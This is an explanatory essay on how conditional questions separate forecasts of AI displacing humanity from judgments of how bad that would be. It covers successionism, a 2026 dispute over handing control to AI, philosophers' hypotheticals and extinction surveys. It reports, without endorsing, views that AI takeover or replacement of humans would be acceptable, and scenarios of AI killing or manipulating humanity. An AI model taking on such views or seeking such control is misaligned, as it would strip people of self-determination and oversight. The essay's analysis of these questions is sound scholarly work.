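# Conditional questions that separate forecasts of AI displacing humans from judgments of whether it would be bad

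## Forecasting that AI will displace humans and judging it bad

A conditional question asks a person to suppose that something has happened and then say how good or bad it would be. In debates about artificial intelligence, people use such questions to separate two opinions that are easy to confuse: a forecast of how likely an outcome is, and a valuation of how good or bad it would be. The outcome in dispute is displacement, in which AI replaces humanity as the main force shaping the future, whether or not humans survive.

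Someone who is unconcerned about AI risk may think displacement very unlikely, or may think it quite likely and not mind. Ways to tell these people apart include hypotheticals that stipulate the outcome, surveys with separate questions about likelihood and badness, and structured conversations to find the claim a disagreement depends on. Few researchers have designed a study for this purpose, so much of the evidence comes from work with other aims.

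People can sound relaxed when they talk about AI displacing humans whether or not they approve of it, as two employees of large AI companies show. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man who casually said he expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently, but that this was not the outcome he preferred. A reporter for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) sat beside a researcher who cheerfully said it would be okay if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

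### Why arguing about probability may settle nothing

Risk analysts commonly define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, a definition that Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, applies to human extinction. For displacement the formula is:

expected badness = probability × badness if it happens

Suppose people rate how bad an outcome would be from 0, if they don't mind it at all, to 100, if it's the worst thing they can imagine. Ana thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will displace humans, and that it would be a total catastrophe. Ben thinks the chance is 40%, and that it would be a bit of a shame.

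| | Probability | Badness if it happens | Expected badness | Expected badness at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 100 | 2 | 80 |
| Ben | 40% | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Ana and Ben give the same answer when a pollster asks how worried they are. If new evidence then persuades both of them that the probability is 80%, Ana's score goes from 2 to 80. Ben accepts the same facts and doesn't reason badly, but his score only goes from 2 to 4 because the probability of displacement matters little to him.

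Suppose that slowing AI development would remove the danger of displacement completely, but that Ana and Ben both rate the harm of slowing it at 10. Ana will favor slowing it once her probability of displacement passes 10%. Ben never will, because his expected badness is only 5 even at a probability of 100%. Evidence of AI progress can't change his mind, so Ana would have to convince him that displacement is worse than a 5, which means arguing about what is worth keeping in a world that humans run.

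A conditional question measures the badness rating directly. If Ana and Ben assume that displacement happens, its probability is 1, so their expected badness equals their ratings of 100 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Ratings can also be negative. For someone who would welcome displacement and rates its badness at −20, the expected badness is −0.4 when the probability is 2% and −16 when it is 80%. Evidence that displacement is more likely would frighten Ana but please this person, who couldn't express that view on a survey scale that only runs from "not worried" to "very worried".

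A person's forecast of whether AI will displace humans may not be independent of their judgment of how bad that would be. The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build AI feel a strong tension between their work and its possible results, and that they drift towards beliefs that relieve it. One such belief is that the risk is not that high, and a less common one is that AI ought to succeed us. If that is right, a person who loses an argument about probability could switch from thinking displacement is unlikely to thinking it would not be very bad, and sound as unworried as before. The essay proposes this mechanism but doesn't measure how often it operates. It might be one source of hidden successionism, which means unstated successionist values that influence someone's stated position on AI risk.

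### Outcomes that people run together

Ben's 40% may cover several different futures. Suppose it consists of a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, which he rates at 100 just as Ana does, and a 38% chance that humans hand their affairs to a kindly AI, which he rates at 0. The expected badness is still 2, and the average badness across his 40% is still 5. But now Ben agrees with Ana on both how likely extinction is and how bad it would be. Any disagreement between them is about the kindly AI, which Ana may not have considered.

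"Would it be bad if AI replaced us?" is a poor question until the questioner says which outcome they mean, because people discuss at least five.

| Outcome | What happens to our species | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of all humans, no successor | It dies out | Nothing that counts as humanity's heir |
| Death of all humans, with successors | It dies out | AI systems that count as heirs carry on |
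| Gradual transformation into posthumans | It changes into something else over time, perhaps leaving some unmodified people | Descendants with machine parts, or minds running as software |
| Survival without control | It lives on, with no say over its future | AI runs things, whether or not anyone agreed to it |
| Handover | It lives on, having deliberately entrusted its future to AI | AI runs things by human choice |

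The last two rows are both disempowerment: humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Handover is the version that they choose.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, has two terms that apply to the upper rows. Terminal extinction means that our species ends, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successor. Death with successors is therefore terminal but not final, as is a transformation that leaves no unmodified humans. Whether an extinction is final depends on what counts as a successor. Torres notes that some writers include an heir in "humanity" only if it has certain properties, such as a moral status comparable to ours. By that standard, an AI with no inner life could kill everyone, fill the galaxy with factories and still leave no successor. Someone who thinks the same AI has experiences would put the event one row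 down.

How people define "human extinction" matters when inferring their values from their statements. Many futurists define humanity broadly enough to include our successors, even nonbiological ones. On their definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear next century without human extinction occurring. Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless without further explanation, because one person may say it to protect our species while another would be glad to see a better species replace us. "Meaningless" is a little strong, since both oppose final extinction. But a survey that leaves "human extinction" undefined will group them together.

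Even people who picture the same event can object to different parts of it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering and early death. On further-loss views, the state is also bad, because it rules out future lives or leaves humanity's projects unfinished. Someone with an equivalence view could rate a massacre by AI at 100 and a slow, painless, voluntary extinction at 0. That person would look like Ana or like Ben depending on which scenario the questioner described.

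### Successionism and the trouble with the label

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, even if humans die out. Its advocates are often open about it. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox quotes him mocking the wish to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, calls humans "an intermediary step" and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

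A Wall Street Journal writer asked Turing Award winner Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, which is very close to a conditional question. Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

Sigal Samuel's Vox article defines AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They hold that because AIs could become our moral superiors, it is wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values, and that we should hand over the world, "Even if that means we go extinct." This definition requires a theory of cosmic evolution and a duty that follows from it, so the company researcher on the hotel balcony, who was merely "okay with it", might not qualify. Yet in the formula his mild attitude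 has nearly the same effect as the full doctrine, because any probability multiplied by a badness of zero is zero.

Press coverage tends to blur this difference between not minding and wanting. Landymore opens *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* by asking what readers would think if some of those figures were "actually pretty okay with" humanity's end. Being okay with that outcome implies a badness near zero, while the hope described in the title implies a negative badness.

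Torres (2026) raised a different objection in October 2026. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* argues that the label covers only one way of wanting our species gone. AI successionists want us to build wholly new minds that push us aside. Many other people in Silicon Valley reject that and want our species replaced by posthumans who are transformed versions of us, people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres sees this as a disagreement within one camp about which kind of extinction is best, and says that journalists who write only about AI successionism leave readers thinking the second group doesn't exist.

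This seems right as a point about measurement. A believer in uploading could truthfully tell a pollster that replacement by AI would be terrible and still welcome a future with no *Homo sapiens*. It is less fair as a criticism of Samuel, because she describes transhumanists and posthumanists at the symposium in her article and says that not everyone there accepted the name "successionist".

Some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans. Torres calls this the coexistence view, as opposed to the replacement view. Torres thinks coexistence is totally implausible, since posthumans would have no reason to keep beings who were useless to them and used up resources. This forecast may be right, but a person who wants coexistence and wrongly expects it to last would not necessarily be content with the extinction Torres predicts. To find out whether they would be, someone would have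 to ask them to suppose that coexistence had failed.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

Successionists are probably a small minority, even among people who work on AI. But people who all want humans to survive also disagree widely about how good or bad displacement would be, as was clear from a public argument in autumn 2026.

It grew partly out of a lecture at Harvard in October by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said the AI industry had silently come to accept that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable" but did not necessarily think it good. Ball urged his listeners to reject the idea. The published version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), appeared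 on 18 November.

Others thought it could be good. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* sets out several forms a handover might take. Teslo reads him as favouring one that he titles "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo finds this closer to a dystopia. She wonders what democracy would mean in such a world and how most of humanity would have consented to it.

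Teslo also raises a different sort of objection when she asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Alexander says what he would want if people had already confirmed the AI's goodness, so doubts about whether they could confirm it are doubts about the forecast. A person could share all of these doubts and still agree with his valuation. Teslo would worry about self-determination even if the AI were perfectly kind.

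Chief executives joined the argument on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the report blurred the distinction between AI governing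 society and AI carrying out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but Axios stood by its story.

Amodei's distinction is fair, whether or not one believes his denial. "Surrendering some decision-making power" could describe a driverless taxi or the end of self-government, so a person's reaction to the phrase doesn't show what they think of either. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supported handover.

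Some people who seem to approve of handing control to AI dislike the idea but see no better option. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only less doomed alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place. The man in Teslo's opening anecdote reasoned similarly. He disliked the idea of an AI ruler, but he saw no other route once superintelligence arrived, and he feared death more.

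Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, a view Williams describes as extremely unpopular with the general public. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what these supporters would say if human control were just as safe. Some might still choose the godlike AI, as Alexander would on Teslo's reading. Others would presumably stop supporting handover, because they backed it only as the alternative to everyone dying.

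## Hypotheticals that fix the outcome and ask whether it is bad

Some people who support handover would presumably stop supporting it if human control were just as safe. To find out which ones, a questioner has to ask them to suppose that it is. This supposition is a stipulation, something the respondent takes as given before judging the outcome. Most conditional questions need several stipulations, because "AI replaces humanity" leaves out so much that two people can answer sincerely while picturing completely different events.

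Richard Sutton asked listeners to imagine that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill us all, and then said, "is it so bad?" Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), describes a much gentler scenario. He imagines artificial creatures with far better lives than ours, and argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Nobody uses force or commits suicide. People have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation is smaller than the last, and the final humans live comfortably with their artificial offspring.

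Nearly everyone objects to mass murder, so indifference to Sutton's scenario reveals much more about a person's values than thinking it bad does. Shiller's scenario leaves out the violence and misery, so someone who still finds it terrible probably minds losing humanity itself. Indifference to it reveals less, since it could come from anyone who cares about welfare regardless of who enjoys it.

### What a questioner has to stipulate

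The questioner should say whether AI kills anyone or the last humans die of old age. Otherwise, someone who answers "it would be terrible" may be objecting to the killing, so the answer won't show what they think of a world without humans.

Consent needs its own stipulation, because an AI could make everyone infertile without their consent and then let them live out their lives in peace. Consent is also hard to word. Torres, in the 2025 paper on extinction by superintelligent AI, imagines a machine so persuasive that it convinces everyone that having children is wrong. People have arguably made a free choice if the machine's arguments are good, but arguably not if it has a superhuman talent for manipulation. If the questioner writes only that "humans agreed to it", respondents have to decide which of these happened, and suspicious ones will rate a world in which AI tricked us.

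The answer may also depend on whether the AI successors would be conscious and, if so, whether their lives would be good. In the *Discussion Thread* for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, one participant warned that the future could be really bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. Someone who expects AIs to treat one another that way could call replacement awful out of pity for the AIs.

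Answers may also depend on what the successors want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a post in 2018 about when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, would be morally valuable. According to a later commentary, *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he distinguished AIs that can suffer, and so deserve our concern, from AIs whose preferences we would be glad to see fulfilled. Christiano worried that compassionate people would slide from caring about an AI's welfare to being happy with whatever it chose to do. People who think of AIs as our children imagine them spreading through the universe and making their own strange art. He thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the spreading and maximizing something like profit. If the question doesn't say what the successors want, a respondent who likes the AIs may still give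 a bad rating because of what they might do with the universe.

Timing matters too. One voter in the forum debate didn't want humans to die out anytime soon but, thinking impartially, didn't much care whether it happened in 500 years or 600. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacement by "superior" beings but accepts very gradual change that each generation endorses, comparing it to our evolution from apes. If the question gives no date, people who answer "bad" might only mean that they don't want it to happen while their children are alive.

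A hypothetical should also specify the alternative to the AI outcome, which is perhaps the easiest stipulation to forget. The same essay expresses sympathy for someone who believes that humanity's end is inevitable and is glad that at least the AIs will carry on, but it criticizes people who would choose that end. Christiano included an alternative in his definition of a "good successor". He would rather give such an AI control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. An AI could fail to meet this demanding standard and still be much better than extinction.

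When Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited members of the forum to the debate, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that he ranked a takeover by misaligned AI below the complete destruction of life on Earth. His reason was that aliens might otherwise settle the same region of space, and their preferences might be closer to ours. If no aliens were nearby, he ranked the takeover above the destruction of life on Earth. His ranking therefore depends on a detail of the comparison that few questioners would think to mention.

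### How a valuation can hide a forecast

If the questioner leaves one of these facts open, respondents fill it in with what they expect. The rating they give to "AI replaces us" is then an average over the kinds of successor they can imagine:

badness of replacement = the sum, over every kind of successor, of (probability of that kind, if AI replaces us) × (badness of that kind)

A conditional question removes the probability that displacement will happen, but not the probabilities of the different ways it could happen.

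Suppose Carla and Dev have identical values. Using Ana and Ben's badness scale from 0 to 100, both rate replacement by conscious AIs with good lives at 10 and replacement by machines with no inner life at 90. Carla thinks successors would probably be conscious, and Dev doubts it. Edith objects to the loss of humanity and gives the same rating whatever replaces it.

| | Carla | Dev | Edith |
|---|---|---|---|
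| Badness if the successors are conscious and live well | 10 | 10 | 74 |
| Badness if they have no inner life | 90 | 90 | 74 |
| Chance that they are conscious and live well | 80% | 20% | Makes no difference |
| Answer to "How bad if AI replaces us?" | 26 | 74 | 74 |

If scientists convinced Dev that the successors would be conscious and happy, his rating would drop from 74 to 10, while Edith's would stay at 74. A pollster who saw only the original ratings would wrongly conclude that Dev shares Edith's values and minds replacement almost three times as much as Carla does. The pollster could have avoided both mistakes by stipulating that the successors are conscious and live well. Carla and Dev would then both answer 10, and Edith would answer 74.

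*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* guesses that people who see little value in a future run by unaligned AIs are often picturing a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips. The guess is plausible, though the evidence for it is weak, a Twitter poll by the essay's author. People with the opposite opinion may be picturing a rosier future. Christiano thought that many of those who would be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they chose to do, agreed that a paperclip maximizer would be a problem but didn't believe that anyone would build one.

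One reader told Christiano that this was wrong. The reader considered paperclip maximizers "not really that bad", rather than unrealistic, because human civilization would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe and our distant descendants probably wouldn't share our values anyway. The reader didn't know how many unworried people underestimated the chance of such an AI and how many thought it would be acceptable, but expected that education would shrink the first group and might enlarge the second. Christiano replied that he had met the second view a few times among futurists and that it seemed pretty rare, though neither he nor the reader had counted how many people held it.

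Christiano's best guess has the same ambiguity. He said that, if forced, he would estimate that the unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to build an aligned one, though with more thought the figure could fall to 0% or rise above 90%. Someone could arrive at 25% by thinking that a quarter of the likely AIs would be wonderful and the rest worthless, or by thinking that all of them would be mediocre. Only someone with the first view has much reason to work out which AIs would be wonderful.

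Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view a bit like Dev's. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, they say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and want nothing that we want, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They oppose building it now because they expect it to kill everyone and leave the galaxies empty. They doubt it would necessarily be conscious, and think even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

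Soares tells a parable about an engineer who takes comfort that an AI's goals will at least be complex. The AI burns every human for fuel, then turns galaxy after galaxy into elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. The shows are complex, since no two puppets speak the same lines, but that doesn't make them worth anything.

Much of the dispute with Sutton could therefore be about what the successors would be like, but not all of it, because Yudkowsky and Soares also call the killing of humanity a tragedy in its own right. To learn how much of their opposition depends on their forecast, someone would have to ask them about a peaceful replacement by conscious, flourishing AIs.

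### Six questions that change one fact at a time

A questioner can find out what a person objects to by starting with a terrible scenario and improving it in steps. In the sequence below, everything happens over about 120 years, and the AIs' aims are unlike ours throughout. In every question but the last, the alternative is that humans stay in charge and live about as well as they do now. The ratings are invented, and negative ones again mean approval.

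| Question: how bad would it be if… | Successionist | Values any conscious mind | Attached to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AIs with no inner life painfully killed all humans and carried on without us? | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. They killed nobody, but made everyone infertile against their will, and the last humans died of old age? | 20 | 90 | 95 |
| 3. They did nothing to anyone, and people freely decided to stop having children? | −10 | 80 | 85 |
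| 4. The AIs were also conscious, with lives about as good as ours? | −10 | 5 | 80 |
| 5. Their lives were far better than ours? | −20 | −30 | 80 |
| 6. Humans would have died out anyway, and without the AIs there would be nobody? | −60 | −80 | −10 |

The successionist in the table is the kind who wants intelligence to carry on in whatever form is most capable. This person dislikes killing and coercion but has no objection left by question 3, when both are gone. The person who values any conscious mind is horrified by question 3, because only unfeeling machines remain, but finds the outcome much less bad at question 4, where the AIs are conscious and can enjoy the future. Once the AIs are conscious, the questioner has to say how good their lives are, so question 4 makes them as good as ours. The person attached to humanity hardly reacts to these changes and gives way only at question 6, where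 refusing the AIs would no longer save anyone.

By question 6 all three approve. If people are asked whether they would be happy for AI to inherit the Earth, and are left to assume that humans are doomed, even someone who would do almost anything to keep humans around could say yes.

Real successionists may not fit the first column. One who insists that a worthy successor must be conscious would answer much as the second person does. The second person, who rates question 5 at −30, accepts the replacement of humanity in that case, so that answer could fairly be called "successionist" even if the person thinks the scenario will never happen and opposes every AI company.

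The question could separate these two views if the alternative were a world where humans and conscious AIs could live well side by side, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope they someday will. A person who cares about human minds along with all the others would probably see our disappearance as a loss again, while someone who thinks that humans are in the way would not.

### Separating the dying from the absence

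In a 2025 paper, Torres asks something close to question 1. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that improves itself, invents a physics we can't understand, and kills everyone on Earth within a week by means that stay mysterious forever. It then uses the atoms in our bodies for its own goals. Torres is quite skeptical that this will happen, but asks whether it would be so bad if it did.

Almost everyone would say yes, including most people who want humanity to die out. Torres uses "the consensus view" for the claim that extinction is bad at least to the extent that it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. People disagree about whether humanity's absence after the last death is also bad.

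Torres graphs a week-long catastrophe whose badness rises in step with the number of dead. When the dead reach 100% of humanity, the line goes flat for people with equivalence views, who count only the process of dying. It rises sharply for people with further-loss views, who also count humanity's absence. The philosophers Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that billions of painful deaths would be very bad but far from the worst thing about extinction, which is that there would be no future generations. The line falls after the last death for people Torres calls pro-extinctionists, who think a world without humans is better than a world with them.

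All three groups would therefore call question 1 bad. Question 3, in which everyone freely stops having children, tests whether people think the absence of humans is bad in itself. People with equivalence views would rate it at about 0. Further-loss theorists would still rate it very badly, as did the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists would welcome it. The difference between a person's ratings of questions 1 and 3 measures how bad they consider the way humans disappear, and question 2 separates the part due to killing from the part due to coercion.

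Replacing question 3 with one about an AI that kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning, wouldn't isolate people's views on the absence of humans. People disagree about whether death harms someone who never feels it. Followers of Epicurus think it doesn't, while others think it's a terrible harm and might give a rating of 90 entirely because of the eight billion lost lives.

Question 3 is imperfect too. People who know they are the last humans may despair in a way that people in an ordinary disaster don't, as Mary Shelley imagined in *The Last Man*. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if nobody had children, suspects the final generation might be so miserable that creating some extra people to phase humanity out gradually could be justified. A respondent with this in mind would judge the last humans' grief as well as humanity's absence, so the questioner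 should add that the last humans are content. Shiller thinks they could be, since they would have each other and their artificial children.

People who don't mind humanity's absence can still care a great deal about AI risk. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and thinks we may have very strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent preference for a human future over an AI one, but its author still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. Both writers might rate question 1 near 100 and question 5 near 0 or below.

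Someone can also welcome humanity's absence without being a successionist. Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm, so he would presumably be sorry to see conscious AIs replace us. He should rate the outcome in question 4 as worse than the one in question 3, though that same change would bring the most relief to someone who values any conscious mind.

### Arguments over the gentlest version

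Question 5 is close to Shiller's proposal. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994) with earlier suggestions that replacement could be desirable.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices and frailties, such as cruelty and aging. He argues that if we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those future people are. Most of us already think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own gain, even though the people who suffered might owe their existence to our choice. Shiller can't find a good reason to accept a duty not to make the future worse while denying a duty to make it better. Since the Earth's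 resources are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans do, he concludes that "the good and decent thing" is to let these creatures take our place.

He answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make life meaningful, he says, we could build AIs with the right amount of both. Improving humans instead would probably be harder than starting from scratch, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and land. To the objection that the world would be less diverse without us, he replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, and that we could also keep a few small communities of humans. Keeping those communities would satisfy some people who want our species to survive, but not those who want humans to run the world.

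Shiller sees three natural places to disagree with him. A skeptic can say that we will never create artificial minds or never know whether we have, that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that we owe very little to future generations. Shiller finds the first objection very reasonable but calls it precarious for anyone who strongly dislikes his conclusion, because a better understanding of minds could remove the doubt. Doubting that AIs will be conscious is a forecast, while the other two objections are value judgments. People who rely on the forecast haven't yet said whether they would mind being replaced by conscious AIs.

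*Why I am not a successionist* would say that humans are irreplaceable to other humans. The essay compares humanity to a family, and its author would never sterilize or kill relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. Shiller would call this attachment understandable but compare it to bias in favor of one's own race or sex.

This looks like a real clash of values, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Shiller, because it includes the killing and coercion he ruled out. A fairer test would ask people whether they would be sorry if all their grandchildren were happy AIs, given that everyone in the family had freely chosen it. Many people would be sorry, and it's not obvious that they would be making the same mistake as a racist.

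Christiano is more cautious than Shiller. He argues that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Part of his case is a version of the golden rule, in which we might treat an unaligned AI as we would want aliens to treat us if they had got here first.

Christiano also offers a thought experiment that he admits is "completely insane". We simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then test whether its members are nice, meaning that they would hand control to a simulated civilization of their own rather than risk extinction. If they pass, we give them our world. If every nice civilization did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

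One commenter objected that a civilization with values so similar to ours would be aligned in every way that mattered. Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want, and by that definition the simulated people are not aligned. But the objection shows why the questioner should stipulate the successors' values. People might be happy to hand the world to kind, curious people in a simulation but refuse to hand it to an automated PepsiCo, even though both are unaligned AI.

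Even so, Christiano would strongly prefer to build an aligned AI, with a good successor as the fallback, because alignment would leave us time to think before doing anything irreversible. Shiller would presumably want humanity to step aside even if we could keep control safely, as long as the artificial creatures would have much better lives. Both accept some form of replacement by AI, but we can distinguish their views by changing the alternative to replacement in the hypothetical.

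### Counting AI as survivors in the EA Forum debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether extra effort does more good by making "our" extinction less likely than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. They voted by placing their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The debate was about priorities, and Tremlett wasn't trying to find out who would welcome AI successors. But voters had to decide whether AI killing all humans would count as extinction, and they disagreed.

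A footnote defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. Tremlett later added an example to the announcement, saying that it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed all humans and went on to live good, conscious lives. He said he would treat this odd result as "a feature not a bug".

In the *Discussion Thread*, a voter others called Owen took the footnote seriously. He thought most AI catastrophes would leave some humans alive, and many of those that killed everyone probably wouldn't count as extinction either, since an intelligence from Earth would still be around to act in the universe. He therefore saw work on AI risk as mostly a way to improve futures where "we" survive, even if all the humans die. He said this work deserved the most attention and voted on the "disagree" side. Another participant thought he had read the scale backwards.

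Another voter complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement, and said they had ignored it when they voted "fairly strongly agree". The two readings differ on a future in which conscious AIs massacre all humans and then flourish. Under the footnote, "we" survive in that future, so preventing the massacre counts as improving a future in which we survive, which is a reason to disagree with the statement. In the ordinary sense of the words, preventing it counts as preventing extinction, which is a reason to agree. Two people who wanted above all to stop this massacre could therefore have voted at opposite ends of the scale.

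The organizer considered changing the footnote so that a world of morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, while extinction would mean that all humans were dead and an AI with no consciousness or moral value had taken over. A participant objected that this would build judgments about moral value into the question, so people who disagreed about those judgments could still disagree about what counted as extinction. It would also be unclear how to classify the outcome if one small part of the AI system had a little moral value.

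The objection seems right. The new footnote would require voters to decide which AIs matter before they knew what they were voting on. It would also move the hidden forecast from Dev's answer to the word "extinction".

Greenblatt thought a takeover by misaligned AI had perhaps a one in three chance of killing nearly all humans within a century, so his vote depended largely on whether a takeover that didn't do this still counted as extinction.

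Avoiding the word would be simpler. A questioner could say that every human is dead and conscious AIs are living good lives, then ask how bad that is. Owen and the voter who ignored the footnote would at least be rating the same event if they accepted the description, which respondents don't always do.

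## Surveys on how bad a described future would be

Psychologists and pollsters have asked thousands of people conditional questions, describing a future and asking what they would think of it. Only some of these futures involve AI, and none of the researchers was trying to find successionists, but their results show how much an answer can change when a questioner adds a sentence or two.

### Extinction compared with near-extinction

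Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how 2,507 people judge human extinction, drawing on the British and American public and students at Oxford University. Of the 183 Americans asked whether extinction would be bad, 78% said yes. The other 22% chose the only alternative, "not bad", so the question did not distinguish people who thought extinction would be good from people who were indifferent. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, offered "good" as a separate answer, and 7 to 9% of their American and Chinese participants chose it.

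People who call extinction bad would also say that about a disaster that killed most of humanity. To find out how much worse they consider extinction, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

- A: There is no catastrophe.
- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

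Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. The researchers asked those who put A first and C last whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. They counted people who chose B and C as finding extinction (C) "uniquely bad", because humanity can recover from B but not from C.

Suppose that there are eight billion people and that badness rises in step with the number of deaths. Someone who also minds losing humanity's future would add that loss to the difference between B and C:

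difference between A and B = 6.4 billion deaths

difference between B and C = 1.6 billion deaths + the loss of humanity's future

The difference between B and C is greater than the difference between A and B only if losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought that loss was as bad as four billion deaths would care about it enormously, but would still choose the difference between A and B as the greater one. So that choice doesn't show that someone holds what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which only the process of dying matters.

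In Parfit's original version, the middle outcome killed 99% of people, which would raise the threshold to about 7.8 billion deaths. Schubert and colleagues used 80% to make a recovery more plausible, but this also made it easier for participants to count as finding extinction uniquely bad. Even so, only 23% of the British participants did, which matches Parfit's expectation that most people would disagree with him.

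### What a reminder can do

The 23% is from participants who read the plain version of the question. The researchers randomly gave other participants one of four variations. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. The third was the plain version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could have a long future after B but not after C. In the fourth, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression.

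The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked A best and C worst. The last column covers a separate group of 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers tried only two versions on this group and on the students.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
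|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilization instead of death | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the percentage in both countries, even though participants could have worked out everything in it for themselves. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think about the victims and neglect the long term. But the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, so perhaps some of the people who responded to it didn't really change their minds.

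The zebra version supports the researchers' explanation without giving such a hint. People presumably feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, which leaves more attention for the fate of the species. This seems more plausible than that people care more about the survival of zebras than about the survival of humans.

Sterilization resembles the earlier hypothetical in which AIs make everyone infertile and let the last humans die of old age. Replacing killing with sterilization doubled the percentage in Britain, but the increase in America was small enough to be chance (p = 0.059). Describing a peaceful end to humanity may therefore get people to think about the absence of humans, but not reliably.

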